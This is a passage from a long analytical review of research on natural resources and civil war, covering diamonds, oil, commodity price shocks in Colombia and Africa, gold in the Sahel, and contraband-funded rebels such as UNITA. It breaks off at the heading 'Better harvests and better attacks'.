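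Fearon thinks Collier and Hoeffler are probably right that better funding for rebels raises the risk of war, but he argues that commodity exports are a poor measure of that funding.

### Dependence and abundance

A country can have a lot of oil without depending on it, as Norway does, or depend on a modest crop because it has nothing else to sell. *Natural Resources and Violent Conflict* (Brunnschweiler and Bulte, 2009) therefore measures abundance and dependence separately. It uses the familiar export ratio for dependence. For abundance, it uses World Bank estimates of natural wealth per person, including minerals, farmland and forests, which count the income this wealth should yield in future.

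Brunnschweiler and Bulte dealt with reverse causality by using instrumental variables. An instrument affects the supposed cause and can affect the outcome only through that cause, so researchers can use it to isolate the part of the cause that conflict did not produce. Brunnschweiler and Bulte predicted each country's resource dependence and income from its latitude, its share of tropical land, its distance from the coast or a navigable river, its openness to trade, whether it had a presidential system, and its resource abundance. They then tested whether these predicted values were related to the start of wars between 1960 and 2004.

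In an ordinary regression, dependence on resources was associated with a higher risk of war, as in earlier work. With instrumental variables, that effect disappeared. The protective effect of income became stronger, and countries with more natural wealth had higher incomes, so abundance seemed to make war slightly less likely. Long periods of peace also went with lower dependence on resources, as we would expect if conflict drives out other industries.

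Reverse causality is clearly a serious problem, but the claim that resource abundance protects countries from war has weaker support. One standard deviation more of natural wealth (a typical difference between countries) lowers the risk of war only from 7.1% to 6.9%. The World Bank figures on natural wealth cover about 100 countries and only two years, 1994 and 2000, so Brunnschweiler and Bulte had to apply the 1994 values to the 1960s. Adding these figures to the ordinary regression reduces the number of wars in the sample from 62 to 38, a worse loss than the one Fearon criticised. Brunnschweiler and Bulte got similar results with mineral and oil data covering more countries, but some of their key results lose statistical significance when each country is compared only with itself over time.

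Trade openness is also a questionable instrument, because it includes the resource exports it is supposed to help predict and fighting can disrupt trade directly. Brunnschweiler and Bulte report that their statistical tests support using it and that dropping it does not change their main results.

The result also depends on what counts as a conflict. The main analysis covered only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. When Brunnschweiler and Bulte switched to a dataset that includes smaller conflicts, resource dependence did raise the risk, even with the instruments. They suggest that resources may trigger small-scale violence without causing full wars. The distinction matters for armed groups because they usually start small. Brunnschweiler and Bulte also left out lootable diamonds, which they say could still have a direct effect.

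### Diamonds in the ground

Researchers looked for measures that war could not easily distort. Geology is one, since fighting does not change whether diamonds lie in deep volcanic rock or in river gravel. *A Diamond Curse?* (Lujala, Gleditsch and Gilmore, 2005) uses a new database of diamond deposits and production that separates secondary (alluvial) diamonds from primary (deep-shaft) ones.

In a simple comparison, countries with diamonds, especially secondary ones, had many more civil wars. Once the model included the usual factors, such as income and population, production of secondary diamonds raised the risk that an ethnic war would start, but not the risk of other kinds of war. Primary diamonds made ethnic war less likely. These opposite effects are some of the better statistical evidence that lootability matters, because the two kinds of stone are equally valuable and a general problem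 with mineral wealth should affect both.

The restriction to ethnic wars is harder to explain, since case studies had linked lootable goods to non-separatist wars. Dividing both diamonds and wars by type also produces many comparisons from few wars, which increases the chance of a misleading result.

Ross counts only 12 wars that began in diamond-producing states between 1960 and 1999, and 29 that began in petroleum-rich ones. The number of diamond producers at war rose from one of 16 in 1982 to five of 16 in 1999. Lujala and colleagues also found a stronger effect after the Cold War, but a change of four countries is weak evidence for a general law. Ross's cut-off is also unusually low. He counts a country as a diamond producer if it produces one dollar's worth per person per year, and explains that he needs this threshold to include all 12 wars. If he had used his petroleum threshold of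 $100 per person, only two diamond producers would have remained in 1999.

### Oil already pumped, and oil still underground

Macartan Humphreys, in *Natural Resources, Conflict, and Conflict Resolution* (2005), compared past oil production and oil reserves as predictors of war. If people rebel to capture future wealth, large reserves should predict war even where little oil has been produced. If oil leads to war by gradually changing the state or the economy, past production should be the better predictor. Humphreys found that the start of wars was more closely linked to past production, which counts against the simplest version of the idea that rebels fight to capture future wealth. He also linked diamond production to a higher risk of war, but did not think the data supported easier rebel finance as the reason.

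Oil production still depends on people's decisions. A government that expects a war may pump faster to pay for weapons, and a war may halt production. Discoveries depend more on chance, because companies choose where to drill but can't control whether they find oil. Two research teams used discoveries to study the link between oil and war, and they reached different conclusions.

Cotet and Tsui (2013), in *Oil and Conflict*, first compared each country with itself over time, using country fixed effects to remove lasting differences between countries, such as their terrain or colonial history. The association between the value of oil reserves and the start of civil wars disappeared, which suggests that oil-rich countries had more wars for reasons other than their oil. But if reserves change slowly, most of the information lies in the differences between countries, which fixed effects discard,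 so the method could miss a real effect. Cotet and Tsui therefore also used the luck involved in exploration to test whether discoveries made political violence more likely, and found little robust evidence that they did. In countries that were not democracies, discoveries led to higher military spending.

*Do giant oilfield discoveries fuel internal armed conflicts?* (Lei and Michaels, 2014) covers only the largest finds since 1946. These raised a country's oil production and exports per person by up to 50%, and increased the incidence of internal armed conflict by about 5–8 percentage points. The increase in conflict was especially large in countries with an armed conflict or coup in the previous decade.

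The two results conflict less than they appear to, because onset and incidence are different outcomes. Incidence counts every year in which a conflict is active. If a discovery stretches a two-year conflict to six years, it adds four years of incidence and no new onset. Lei and Michaels find a stronger effect in countries with recent violence, which fits this reading, though a discovery could also restart a conflict that had stopped. The size of the find probably matters too, since a giant field can transform a government's budget and the value of controlling the surrounding region, while a small one may change little.

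Military spending could explain why the average effect of oil on conflict is so hard to find. Oil gives opponents more to fight over, but it also gives the government money to deter or defeat them. Which effect is larger should depend on how secure the government was before the discovery. Different definitions of conflict may also contribute, but they are probably not the whole explanation, since Cotet and Tsui found no link between oil wealth and coup attempts either. The studies differ in several ways at once, so readers cannot tell from the main results which difference matters most.

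Location is another reason to distrust the average. *Oil Price Shocks and Conflict Escalation* separates onshore from offshore oil and uses changes in world prices to address endogeneity. The average effect of all oil on conflict was insignificant, but onshore oil made conflict more likely and offshore oil tended to reduce it. This fits Le Billon's ratings of rebel access to oil. A study that combines the two may therefore find no effect even though both matter.

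### Recording what each group earns from

These measures all describe countries, so they show whether a country has diamonds but not whether a particular rebel group sold any. Ross came closer by counting the civil wars that rebels funded partly with contraband. They did so in seven of the 92 that began between 1945 and 1988, and in eight of the 36 that began afterwards. But this count classifies whole wars, so it doesn't distinguish a group that relied on gems from a rival that had none.

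The Rebel Contraband Dataset, which James Igoe Walsh and co-authors published in 2018, records the resources and crimes that individual rebel groups earned money from in a given year and the methods they used, such as extortion, theft or smuggling. Researchers can compare groups within one war, or follow a group as it moves from one source of income to another. They can also distinguish a group that taxes miners from one that robs them, which is not possible with country-level data.

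The dataset does not measure how much a group earned. A rebel group that occasionally stops a timber truck and one that earns hundreds of millions of dollars from diamonds can both count as profiting from natural resources. Without amounts, it is hard to test whether more money makes a group larger, or whether a small steady income is enough for it to survive. Reporting is also uneven, since investigators are more likely to notice smuggling by a large group in a well-covered war. The data cover only groups that already exist, so they cannot show why other places with the same resources had no rebellion.

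*A meta-analysis of natural resources and conflict* (William O'Brochta, 2019) combined the statistical results of dozens of studies, which used many different measures and designs, and found no overall relationship between resources and conflict. This is good evidence against the broad claim that natural resources cause war, but much weaker evidence against narrower claims about alluvial diamonds or onshore oil, because an average across resources can be close to zero when some raise the risk of war and others lower it.

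## What happens to violence when commodity prices change?

Researchers use changes in world prices to study what happens when a resource suddenly becomes more valuable. Maps of diamond deposits cannot show this because they stay the same from year to year. World prices move sharply, often for reasons unrelated to any local war, so researchers treat these movements as natural experiments, meaning outside events that change the supposed cause without resulting from the conflict.

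### How the design works

Researchers choose a good whose price no local group can influence, and find out how much of it each district produced before the price changed. Multiplying the two gives the district's exposure in each year. A district without coffee has no exposure whatever the price does, and one with 4,000 hectares is twice as exposed as one with 2,000. The researchers then estimate an equation of this form:

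violence in a district in a given year = district effect + year effect + β × (earlier production × logarithm of world price) + controls + error

The district effect removes lasting differences between districts, as the country fixed effects do between countries in the oil studies. The year effect removes anything that affects the whole country at once, such as a national ceasefire. β then measures whether violence changes more in the exposed districts than in the others when the price changes.

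Suppose the coffee price halves. Attacks rise from two a year to five in a district that grows coffee, and from one to two in a district that doesn't. Researchers comparing the two districts would attribute only two of the three additional attacks in the coffee district to the price, because attacks also rose by one where nobody grows coffee.

This comparison shows that price changes affect violence only under certain conditions. Fighting in the districts must not move the world price. The production figures must predate the shock, because war changes what people grow. Violence in the two kinds of district must have been likely to follow parallel trends if the price had not changed. Nobody can observe this directly, but similar trends in earlier years make it more plausible. The shock in one district also must not affect violence in another. If guerrillas leave one district to fight in another,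 violence falls in the first and rises in the second, and the comparison counts the move twice.

Even when all of this holds, β measures only differences between districts. If a higher oil price pays for a stronger army that reduces violence everywhere, the year effect absorbs that reduction and β does not include it.

### Wages and loot

A price rise can push violence in either direction. Dube and Vargas (2007), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, derived both effects from one model, which they adapted from the economists Ernesto and Pedro Dal Bó. People in the model either work for a wage or join an armed group that steals local tax revenue. More raiders steal a larger share, but each additional raider adds less. People keep joining until a raider's take equals the wage:

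share stolen × tax revenue ÷ number of raiders = wage

In a town that collects 100 in tax, ten raiders could steal 40, or 4 each. Twenty could steal 60, or 3 each, and thirty could steal 69, or 2.3 each. If the farm wage is 3, twenty people become raiders. If a fall in the coffee price then cuts the wage to 2.3, ten more join, although there is no more to steal than before. Lower wages increase violence because people give up less income by fighting. This is called the opportunity-cost effect.

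Now suppose the wage stays at 3 and a higher oil price raises the town's revenue to 130. Thirty raiders can take about 90, or 3 each, so again ten more people join. Violence increases because there is more wealth to seize, which is called the rapacity effect.

The dominant effect should depend on how much labour the good needs. Workers have to pick Colombian coffee by hand on steep slopes, so much of a price rise goes into wages. An oil field employs few people, and most of the extra money goes to the company and the government. A higher coffee price should therefore reduce violence, and a higher oil price should increase it. In the full model, a higher oil price also shrinks the industries that employ most people, which lowers wages and makes the increase in violence larger.

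The effect of price changes on violence is harder to predict for artisanal gold and alluvial diamonds. Mining them employs many diggers, but they are also easy to steal, so the theory doesn't determine which effect should be larger.

### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Dube and Vargas (2013) tested these predictions on 978 Colombian municipalities between 1988 and 2005. The war involved the government, the left-wing guerrillas of FARC and the smaller National Liberation Army, and right-wing paramilitaries. The paramilitaries grew out of private armies that landowners and drug barons had formed against guerrilla extortion. The records of violence came from 25 newspapers and a network of Catholic priests, who reported incidents in remote places that journalists rarely covered.

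Colombia was the world's second-largest coffee exporter for most of the period, so fighting there could have raised the world price by cutting harvests. Dube and Vargas therefore used only the price movements they could predict from the exports of Brazil, Vietnam and Indonesia, which grew for reasons unrelated to Colombia's war. Brazil planted in frost-free regions after losing its 1994 harvest and later devalued its currency, and Vietnam's government promoted exports. The coffee acreage figures dated from 1997, the middle of the period, so Dube and Vargas predicted acreage from rainfall and temperature. Oil was simpler because Colombia supplied less than 1% of world oil exports and the production figures came from 1988.

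The coffee price halved between 1997 and 2003, and the oil price almost quadrupled between 1998 and 2005. The article gives these changes as a 68% fall and a 137% rise because it uses differences in logarithms.

When coffee prices fell, the average coffee municipality had 18% more guerrilla attacks, 31% more paramilitary attacks, 22% more clashes and 14% more deaths, relative to places without coffee. Dube and Vargas estimate 1,013 additional deaths over seven years, though the result for deaths is significant only at the 10% level. When oil prices rose, paramilitary attacks rose by 14% in the average oil municipality, but guerrilla attacks, clashes and deaths did not change significantly.

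These percentages don't quite match the regression they come from. Its coefficient for guerrilla attacks implies that the average coffee municipality would have about 0.63 more attacks a year at the 2003 coffee price than at the 1997 price, which is more than the average of 0.49 for all municipalities. The article reports 0.09, apparently because it divides 0.63 by the seven years of the slump, even though the regression already counts attacks per year. It seems to do the same with the oil figure, dividing by eight. The direction of both effects is therefore more reliable than their size.

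Evidence on wages and working hours supports the opportunity-cost explanation for coffee. In household surveys from 1998 to 2005, a 1% fall in the coffee price was associated with 0.56% lower wages and 0.43% fewer working hours in the average coffee municipality, relative to places without coffee. Over the whole price fall, these estimates imply a loss of about a third in hourly wages and a quarter in hours. The wage result is significant only at the 10% level. Oil prices had no significant effect on wages or hours.

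The evidence for rapacity is thinner. The near-quadrupling of the oil price raised the average oil municipality's capital revenue, which includes royalties, by only about 5%. Municipalities received a small share of the royalties, most of which went into a stabilisation fund. That increase seems too small to attract many attacks, but armed groups could also steal the oil itself. Paramilitaries drilled into pipelines so often that Colombia's main pipeline became known as "the flute". Unlike guerrillas, they also abducted more politicians and community leaders in oil municipalities when the price rose, which fits an attempt to extort local budgets.

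Dube and Vargas also tested several other explanations. Satellite images did not show coffee farmers switching to coca on any significant scale. The army did not withdraw from coffee areas, and its attacks there increased. Local councils did not seem to be hiring paramilitaries to protect the oil, because the effect was no larger where parties linked to paramilitaries held the council, and paramilitary massacres rose with the oil price. Unemployed coffee workers did not seem to be raiding oil towns next door either, because the results held when the analysis left out neighbouring municipalities.

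Other goods followed the same pattern. Higher prices for coal and gold were associated with more violence where people mined them, while higher prices for sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco were associated with less violence where people grew them. However, the crop figures date from 2005, so they may partly reflect the war. The evidence for both mechanisms is indirect because there were no direct data on how many people joined armed groups or how much those groups stole.

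### Mines across Africa

Berman, Couttenier and colleagues (2017), in *This mine is mine!*, applied the design to all of Africa. They divided the continent into squares of about 55 by 55 kilometres and recorded which squares had active mines for any of 14 minerals between 1997 and 2010. They measured violence with the Armed Conflict Location and Event Dataset (ACLED), which draws on press and other reports and includes political violence regardless of the number of deaths. They compared each square with itself over time and controlled for anything that affected a whole country in a given year.

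When the price of the local mineral rose by one standard deviation, the yearly probability of a violent event in a mining square rose from 16.9% to 22.5%. Berman and colleagues estimate that the long rise in mineral prices over the period, which most scholars attribute to demand from countries such as China and India, accounts for 14–24% of the average violence across African countries. Price rises also led to riots and protests, so armed groups did not commit all of this violence.

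They also looked at what rebel groups do with the money. When prices rose for minerals in a rebel group's ethnic homeland, the group fought more outside that homeland. Because ACLED records who wins each battle, they could also follow groups that captured a mining area. Each capture roughly tripled the group's later fighting, including elsewhere in the country.

This is some of the most direct evidence that resource income helps armed groups expand. If a mine were only something to fight over, we would expect fighting to concentrate around it. Fighting that spreads to places without mines suggests that the group is spending the proceeds on war. But the estimate of a threefold increase is weaker evidence than the price results, because groups don't capture mines at random. A group that is already growing, or has just found a foreign sponsor, is more likely both to capture a mine and to fight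 more afterwards. Changes in world prices don't depend on whether a group is already growing, so the homeland result is more convincing, although we learn less from it about how much a single mine is worth.

Payments from mining companies to armed groups may partly explain the link. Human Rights Watch accused AngloGold Ashanti of paying and transporting a rebel group that controlled a gold area in Ituri, in eastern Congo, in 2003–2004. Berman and colleagues found that mining was associated with violence mainly where the mines had foreign owners. This association was weaker where those owners followed corporate responsibility standards or operated in less corrupt countries.

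### Do price shocks start wars?

Colombia was at war throughout the years that Dube and Vargas studied, so their results concern how intense a war is and where it is fought, not whether it begins. In *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, Bazzi and Blattman (2014) tested whether price shocks start wars, using data on whole countries, and found no effect, even for large shocks in high-risk countries. Rising prices seemed to make existing wars slightly shorter and less deadly. They concluded that higher state revenue does not encourage people to fight for control of the state, but may help governments fight rebels and give individuals less reason to join them. In an earlier version of the paper, Bazzi and Blattman (2011) also warned that the literature had probably been distorted by errors and by publication bias, in which journals prefer positive results and failed tests go unpublished.

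National and local results can differ and both be correct. A price rise might move fighting towards oil fields without increasing the total. It can also pay for a stronger army, as an oil discovery can. National figures also combine places that a price change affects in opposite ways. According to *Food fights*, a research summary from the International Growth Centre, higher food prices in Africa reduce large-scale conflict in farming areas but increase it in cities, where people buy their food.

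The result on onset may also depend on how researchers build the price index. Bazzi and Blattman built one for each of 118 countries by combining the prices of its export commodities, giving more weight to those that had recently made up more of its exports. Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, objects that the conflict itself can change these weights. Suppose coffee and copper each make up half of a country's exports. Unrest spreads in the coffee region, farmers leave, and coffee falls to a fifth of exports. The index now mostly follows copper, so a later collapse in the coffee price barely changes it. As with commodity dependence, using figures from a few years earlier doesn't solve this.

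Ciccone used the same data but fixed each country's weights. A one-standard-deviation rise in agricultural prices reduced the likelihood of civil war onset by about 30% of its baseline. With changing weights, the effect was less than half as large in most cases and not significant. He has good reason to prefer fixed weights, which economists were already recommending in 1995. His result weakens the claim that price shocks never start wars, but it supports only the opportunity-cost effect. His combined index for minerals, metals, oil and gas mostly had no significant effect on onset, so there is still little country-level evidence that a rise in the value of loot starts civil wars.

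### What the studies show together

*Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, a meta-analysis by Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2020; journal version 2021), combines the results of studies that use this design. They found 376 relevant studies among 3,346 search results, and 46 of these met their standard for a natural experiment. They could put 88 estimates from 37 of those 46 on a common scale. William O'Brochta's earlier meta-analysis left out work on prices, so the two draw on different evidence.

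The table shows how much conflict changes, in standard deviations, when the price rises by one standard deviation. The fixed-effects method estimates the average effect within these studies and gives the most weight to the most precise ones. The random-effects method assumes that the true effect varies from place to place, so it is a better guide to places nobody has studied.

| Commodity | Estimates | Fixed effects (p-value) | Random effects (p-value) |
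|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 45 | −0.021 (below 0.001) | −0.009 (0.17) |
| Oil and gas | 13 | +0.010 (0.001) | +0.010 (0.001) |
| Artisanal minerals | 16 | +0.004 (0.03) | +0.004 (0.07) |
| Commercial minerals | 4 | 0.000 (0.90) | +0.003 (0.40) |
| Several types combined | 10 | +0.004 (0.59) | +0.006 (0.73) |
| All, with each type weighted equally | 88 | −0.001 (0.62) | +0.004 (0.22) |

Blair and colleagues, like O'Brochta, found no average effect, and their separate estimates show that the effects of different commodities cancel out. The oil result is the most consistent, with the same estimate under both methods. The agricultural result is larger but varies much more between studies, and it is not significant under random effects. Some of that variation may come from how crops are grown. In the Philippines, higher banana prices increased conflict only where large plantations grew the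 fruit.

Prices can move by many standard deviations, so the small numbers in the table can imply much larger changes in violence. Blair and colleagues applied their average estimates to two past price rises. A 191% rise in coffee prices between 1993 and 1998 would reduce attacks by about 55% of their initial level, and a 116% rise in oil prices between 1998 and 2000 would increase paramilitary attacks by about 16%.

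The evidence on minerals is less settled. The effect for artisanal minerals suggests that the rapacity effect slightly outweighs the opportunity-cost effect when a good is both easy to loot and labour-intensive. But this result depends heavily on one very precise study of diamonds and is no longer significant when that study is given less weight. The large effect that Berman and colleagues found counts under commercial minerals because their data leave out small-scale and illegal mines, yet the average effect in that category is close to zero. Blair and colleagues are reluctant to conclude much from this because they have only four estimates.

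### Gold in the Sahel

Gold cost about $2,600 an ounce at the start of 2025, passed $4,000 that October and passed $5,000 in January 2026. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger have both industrial mines and many artisanal gold miners, and groups linked to al-Qaeda and Islamic State operate in all three countries. ACLED and journalists have reported attacks on mining sites, levies on miners and abductions of foreign mine workers, some for ransom. The rising gold price may be making the war worse, but these reports are not enough to establish that.

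That may be true, and the world gold price meets the design's first condition, since no armed group in the Sahel can influence it. But violence around the mines began well before the price rise. In June 2021, when gold cost about $1,900 an ounce, attackers killed more than 130 people in Solhan, a village beside an artisanal gold site in Burkina Faso. The armed groups were already expanding, so more attacks near mines in 2025 could reflect that expansion rather than the higher price.

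Soldiers had also taken power in all three countries, French troops had left, and the United Nations had ended its peacekeeping mission in Mali. These changes probably affected gold areas more than other areas, because many artisanal mines are in remote districts where the departure of foreign troops mattered most. Comparing the two kinds of area therefore probably doesn't remove the effects of these changes. In September 2025, the al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM also began attacking fuel convoys to Mali, which could raise both the cost of mining and the level of violence.

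The gold price also rose for most of this period, so anything else that steadily worsened in gold districts over the same months will look like an effect of gold. In Colombia, by contrast, the coffee price fell, recovered and fell again, so it was possible to check whether the difference in violence between coffee areas and other areas changed with it.

A proper test would need a map of gold sites from before 2025, including the unlicensed ones that commercial databases omit, and data on violence from several earlier years. It would also have to check whether fighters had simply moved to the mines from other districts. The violence data may also be unreliable, because the military governments restrict journalists and a high gold price may draw the remaining coverage toward mines.

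## Does contraband money help rebels win, or only keep fighting?

There is very little evidence that contraband money helps rebels win. It clearly goes with long wars, though researchers dispute why, and there is good evidence from Afghanistan that it pays for more and better attacks. A group survives if it is still fighting next year, grows if it adds fighters, weapons or territory, and wins if it takes the capital, secedes or forces a settlement on its own terms. Money might help with one of these and not the others, so more attacks in a gold-mining district don't show whether the group behind them is any closer to its aims.

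### Seventeen long wars

Fearon (2004), in *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?*, sorted 128 civil wars from 1945 to 1999 by length and looked for traits common among the longest and among the shortest. Each war killed at least 1,000 people in total, at least 100 a year on average and at least 100 on each side. In 17 of the wars, he found evidence that the rebels relied heavily on producing or trafficking contraband such as opium, cocaine or gems. He estimates that these wars have a median length of 28.1 years and a mean of 48.2 years, compared with 6.0 and 8.8 years for the rest.

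The mean of 48 years is high for data that cover only 55 years because 10 of the 17 wars were still going on when the data ended. Fearon fitted a curve to the wars' lengths to project how long the unfinished ones would last, so the estimate depends heavily on those projections. The simple averages that Ross reports from the same data are 16.6 years for wars with contraband and 7.5 for those without.

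Fearon also estimated the effect of contraband alongside four other features that seemed to affect how long wars last. Wars that began as coups or popular revolutions were short, as were wars in Eastern Europe and, less clearly, wars in territory separated from the capital by sea or another country. "Sons of the soil" wars, in which an ethnic minority fights settlers from the majority or a state that takes its region's resources, were very long. Controlling for these features, he estimated that contraband made a war about 2.6 times as long. The estimated median was 19.8 years (95% confidence interval 10 to 39) for a war with contraband but none of the other four features, and 7.7 years for a war with none of the five.

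Fearon chose these features by inspecting the same wars he then used to measure their effects. He admits in a footnote that he should have set aside a third or half of the cases at random and used them to test the patterns he found in the others. Anyone who searches a varied list of wars for common features will find some by chance, so the usual significance tests make the result look firmer than it is. He may also have been more likely to identify contraband funding in long wars, because journalists and historians have many more chances to notice drug trafficking in a thirty-year war than in a two-year one. Fearon suspects that any rebel group that survives long enough may end up in the drug trade.

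### Why rebels don't believe a promise of autonomy

It isn't obvious why money should prolong a war, even if it keeps the rebels fed. War destroys lives and property, so both sides could do better by dividing what they are fighting over. They may fight at first because each overestimates its chances, but after ten or twenty years of similar fighting, each should have a good idea of what the other can do.

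Fearon's explanation is that the government cannot make a believable promise, which economists call a commitment problem. The government is most willing to offer a region autonomy when it is weak, perhaps after an economic crisis or the loss of foreign aid. The rebels expect the government to recover, and nothing would then stop it from taking the autonomy back.

An example with invented numbers shows how the rebels' income makes this worse. Suppose a region is worth 100 a year to whoever controls it. In peacetime the government is weak one year in ten, and the rebels can start a war only then. In each year of war, each side has a 5% chance of winning, so the average war lasts ten years. If the rebels win, they keep the region for good. If the government wins, it controls the region until it is next weak and the rebels try again. The government breaks even while the war lasts, and both sides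 value next year's income at 90% of this year's.

A government that has recovered its strength could break its promise and take the full 100. It would enjoy some good years and then face another war. With these numbers, breaking the deal is worth as much to the government as a steady 59 a year. It will keep a deal only if it gets at least 59, so the rebels can count on 41 at most.

| | Rebels break even during the war | Rebels clear 50 a year during the war |
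|---|---|---|
| Least the rebels will accept | 27 | 57 |
| Most a strong government will let them keep | 41 | 41 |
| Can a deal last? | Yes, between 27 and 41 | No |

In the first column, fighting is worth 27 a year to the rebels because they might win. With an income of 50 a year from opium or gems, they lose much less by waiting, so they hold out for 57. Both sides would be better off with a 60–40 split in the rebels' favour, because continuing the war is worth 57 to the rebels and 13 to the government. But the government would break that deal as soon as it was strong, and the rebels know it. With these numbers, paying the rebels more in years when the government is weak and less when it is strong wouldn't save the deal either.

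So contraband prolongs the war by raising what the rebels must be offered for peace to a level that the government cannot be trusted to deliver, rather than by making peace worthless to them. Fearon also describes a bleaker case, in which each side earns more from the war than it would get if the other controlled the region, so both can go on fighting even with no chance of winning.

Fearon's model fits the pattern he found, but he offers it as a conjecture. He wrote it after seeing the data, and it considers only whether the government will break its promises, although a region that gains autonomy may also use that autonomy to demand more. The model predicts that contraband should make negotiated settlements rarer, which others can check.

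### Where the later studies disagree

*On the Duration of Civil War* (Collier, Hoeffler and Söderbom, 2004) found that large conflicts between 1960 and 2000 ended sooner when the prices of a country's commodity exports fell, possibly because low prices left rebels with less money. But Bazzi and Blattman found that rising prices made wars slightly shorter. Both studies measured the prices of a whole country's exports, which may fund the government more than the rebels. The results could therefore differ because the studies covered different mixes of exports or different periods, and neither shows what happens when a rebel group's own income rises.

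Collier and colleagues also compared three accounts of why rebels keep fighting. Rebellion could be an investment that pays off after victory, a business that pays while the war lasts, or a mistake by people who overrate their chances. They concluded that the evidence was incompatible with the investment account and consistent with the other two.

In *The spoils of nature*, Lujala (2010) mapped gemstone deposits and oil and gas fields and checked which lay inside the area where each war was fought. Conflicts lasted about twice as long when rebels had access to gemstones, oil or gas. For oil and gas, this was true even where there was no production. That looks very much like investment, because an undeveloped field yields no oil or gas to sell during the war. Lujala suggests that rebels will fight for a long time if the future prize is large enough. They may also raise money early by selling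 "booty futures", or rights to resources they hope to capture, so even an undeveloped field could help fund the fighting.

Her measure avoids one weakness in Fearon's, because a long war cannot create oil deposits. But a longer war may spread over more territory and so take in more deposits.

Lujala's study found that resources outside the conflict zone had no effect on how long wars lasted. Ross also found no effect when he replaced Fearon's contraband measure with each country's production of oil and diamonds. Only the contraband measure predicted longer wars, and it still did when he left out Burma, Colombia and India, which had the longest contraband-funded wars. These results suggest that resources prolong wars mainly by funding rebels, rather than by changing the national economy or the state.

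Ross was still not convinced that the money caused the long wars. Rebels in Afghanistan fought for four years before they sold much contraband, those in Angola for ten, and those in Cambodia for eleven. Colombia's guerrillas fought for almost twenty, so contraband can't explain how they survived that long. The longer a group survives, the more time it has to build a smuggling network, so a long war could itself lead to contraband sales.

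Humphreys found that diamond production was associated with shorter wars, because one side was more likely to win militarily. This seems to contradict both Fearon and Lujala, but his measure covers a whole country and does not record who sells the diamonds. As Ross points out, money should prolong a war if it goes to the weaker side and shorten it if it goes to the stronger.

### Smuggling and extortion

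In *Rebel Natural Resource Exploitation and Conflict Duration*, Conrad, Greene and colleagues (2019) used the Rebel Contraband Dataset to test whether the way rebels earn money affects how long conflicts last. They studied 195 conflicts between 1990 and 2009, each between one government and one rebel group. Conflicts lasted 2.9 years on average when the rebels earned no significant income from natural resources, 5.71 years when they did, and 6.14 years when they smuggled the resources. These figures are far below Fearon's, partly because the researchers covered only twenty years and counted a conflict as over once it killed fewer than 25 people in a year.

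Conrad and colleagues expected smuggling to do more than extortion to help groups survive. A group that extorts money from a mine has to stay near it, and the army knows where the mine is. A smuggling group can change its routes, its goods and the borders it crosses. Al-Qaeda in the Islamic Maghreb, which has long smuggled goods across the Sahara, moved its operations elsewhere when French and other troops retook northern Mali in 2013. Smugglers can also bring weapons and fuel in along the routes they use to take drugs or gems out.

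The results fit this argument, but less neatly than the paper suggests. Analyzed separately, smuggling and extortion were each associated with longer conflicts. When the analysis included both, the estimates implied that smuggling cut the chance of a conflict ending in a given year by about 41%, and extortion by about 22%, but only the smuggling estimate was statistically significant. The evidence for smuggling is therefore stronger, but the margins of error overlap too widely to show that extortion matters less.

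In a study of 195 conflicts, groups that smuggled were no more likely to win than other groups. Resource income was also not significantly related to the chance of a peace agreement, although Fearon's bargaining model predicts that it should make agreements rarer. Smuggling did make conflicts less likely to end with the fighting simply dying down. This suggests that the money mainly keeps groups active that would otherwise have faded away. The study is not a decisive test of Fearon's model, because it included few peace agreements and could easily miss a moderate effect.

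Conrad and colleagues describe their findings as correlations. They compared smuggling groups with otherwise similar groups and got the same results, but they could match groups only on things they could measure. Well-organised rebels with good contacts across a border might both smuggle more and survive longer, and no dataset records organisation or contacts of that kind well.

Military strength has a different effect from money. In the same study, conflicts ended sooner when the rebels were good at obtaining weapons. *Geography, Rebel Capability, and the Duration of Civil Conflict* (Buhaug, Gates and Lujala, 2009) likewise found that wars lasted longer in regions with valuable minerals but ended sooner when the rebels were militarily strong. A government may have to make concessions to a strong group or concentrate its forces to defeat it, but it can leave a weak one alone for decades.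 Contraband money may therefore lengthen a war if the rebels use it just to survive, but shorten the war if they build an army with it.

### How large an army can diamonds pay for?

Money limits the size of a group that pays for its own upkeep:

largest number of fighters = yearly revenue ÷ yearly cost of one fighter

UNITA is a useful example because its diamond revenue was so large. Le Billon's upper estimate is $3 billion over the 1990s, or $300 million a year. The cost of supporting a fighter is much less certain. If food, clothing, pay, ammunition and transport cost $3,000 a year per fighter, that revenue could have supported 100,000 fighters, but only 30,000 if they cost $10,000. The United Nations registered about 70,000 people as UNITA troops during the peace process of the mid-1990s, though some were probably not real soldiers. Divided among them, $300 million a year is about $4,300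 each.

This estimate is an upper limit. UNITA's diamonds probably paid for fewer soldiers, because traders and commanders took a share of the revenue. The average also hides large differences between years. UNITA shifted some of its costs onto villagers by taking their food and labour. The estimate is also only a headcount, and paid recruits may be less committed than volunteers.

An armed group has to pay for weapons and soldiers from the same revenue. A guerrilla needs a rifle and food, but a conventional army also needs tanks, artillery, fuel, spare parts and aircraft to deliver them. If UNITA had spent $200 million of its $300 million on these, the remaining $100 million would have supported only about 33,000 fighters at $3,000 each. More revenue can therefore make a group better armed without making it larger.

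UNITA used its diamond income to build a conventional army. It held towns and large parts of the countryside after it rejected its defeat in the 1992 election. It bought heavy weapons during the peace that followed the 1994 Lusaka agreement, and full-scale war resumed in late 1998. UNITA besieged the cities of Kuito and Malanje but couldn't take them. In late 1999, the Angolan army captured UNITA's headquarters towns in the central highlands, and UNITA went back to guerrilla warfare. Government soldiers killed its leader, Jonas Savimbi, in February 2002, and his successors signed a ceasefire within two months.

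The diamonds didn't bring UNITA victory partly because the government earned several times as much from offshore oil. UNITA also gave up much of the protection that guerrillas have when it fought as a conventional army. Tanks need roads and fuel depots, and aircraft need runways, so the government could find UNITA's forces and attack them. The diamond fields were fixed targets too, and each one the government took made UNITA's remaining forces harder to supply. International sanctions on UNITA's diamonds, fuel and weapons added to these difficulties.

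Diamonds probably prolonged Angola's civil war. UNITA lost its main foreign backers, the United States and South Africa, around the end of the Cold War, and without diamond money it might have had to settle in the early 1990s. Instead it fought for about another decade and lost completely. This fits Humphreys's finding that diamond wars tend to end in military victory, though not necessarily for the side that sells the diamonds.

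### Better harvests and better attacks

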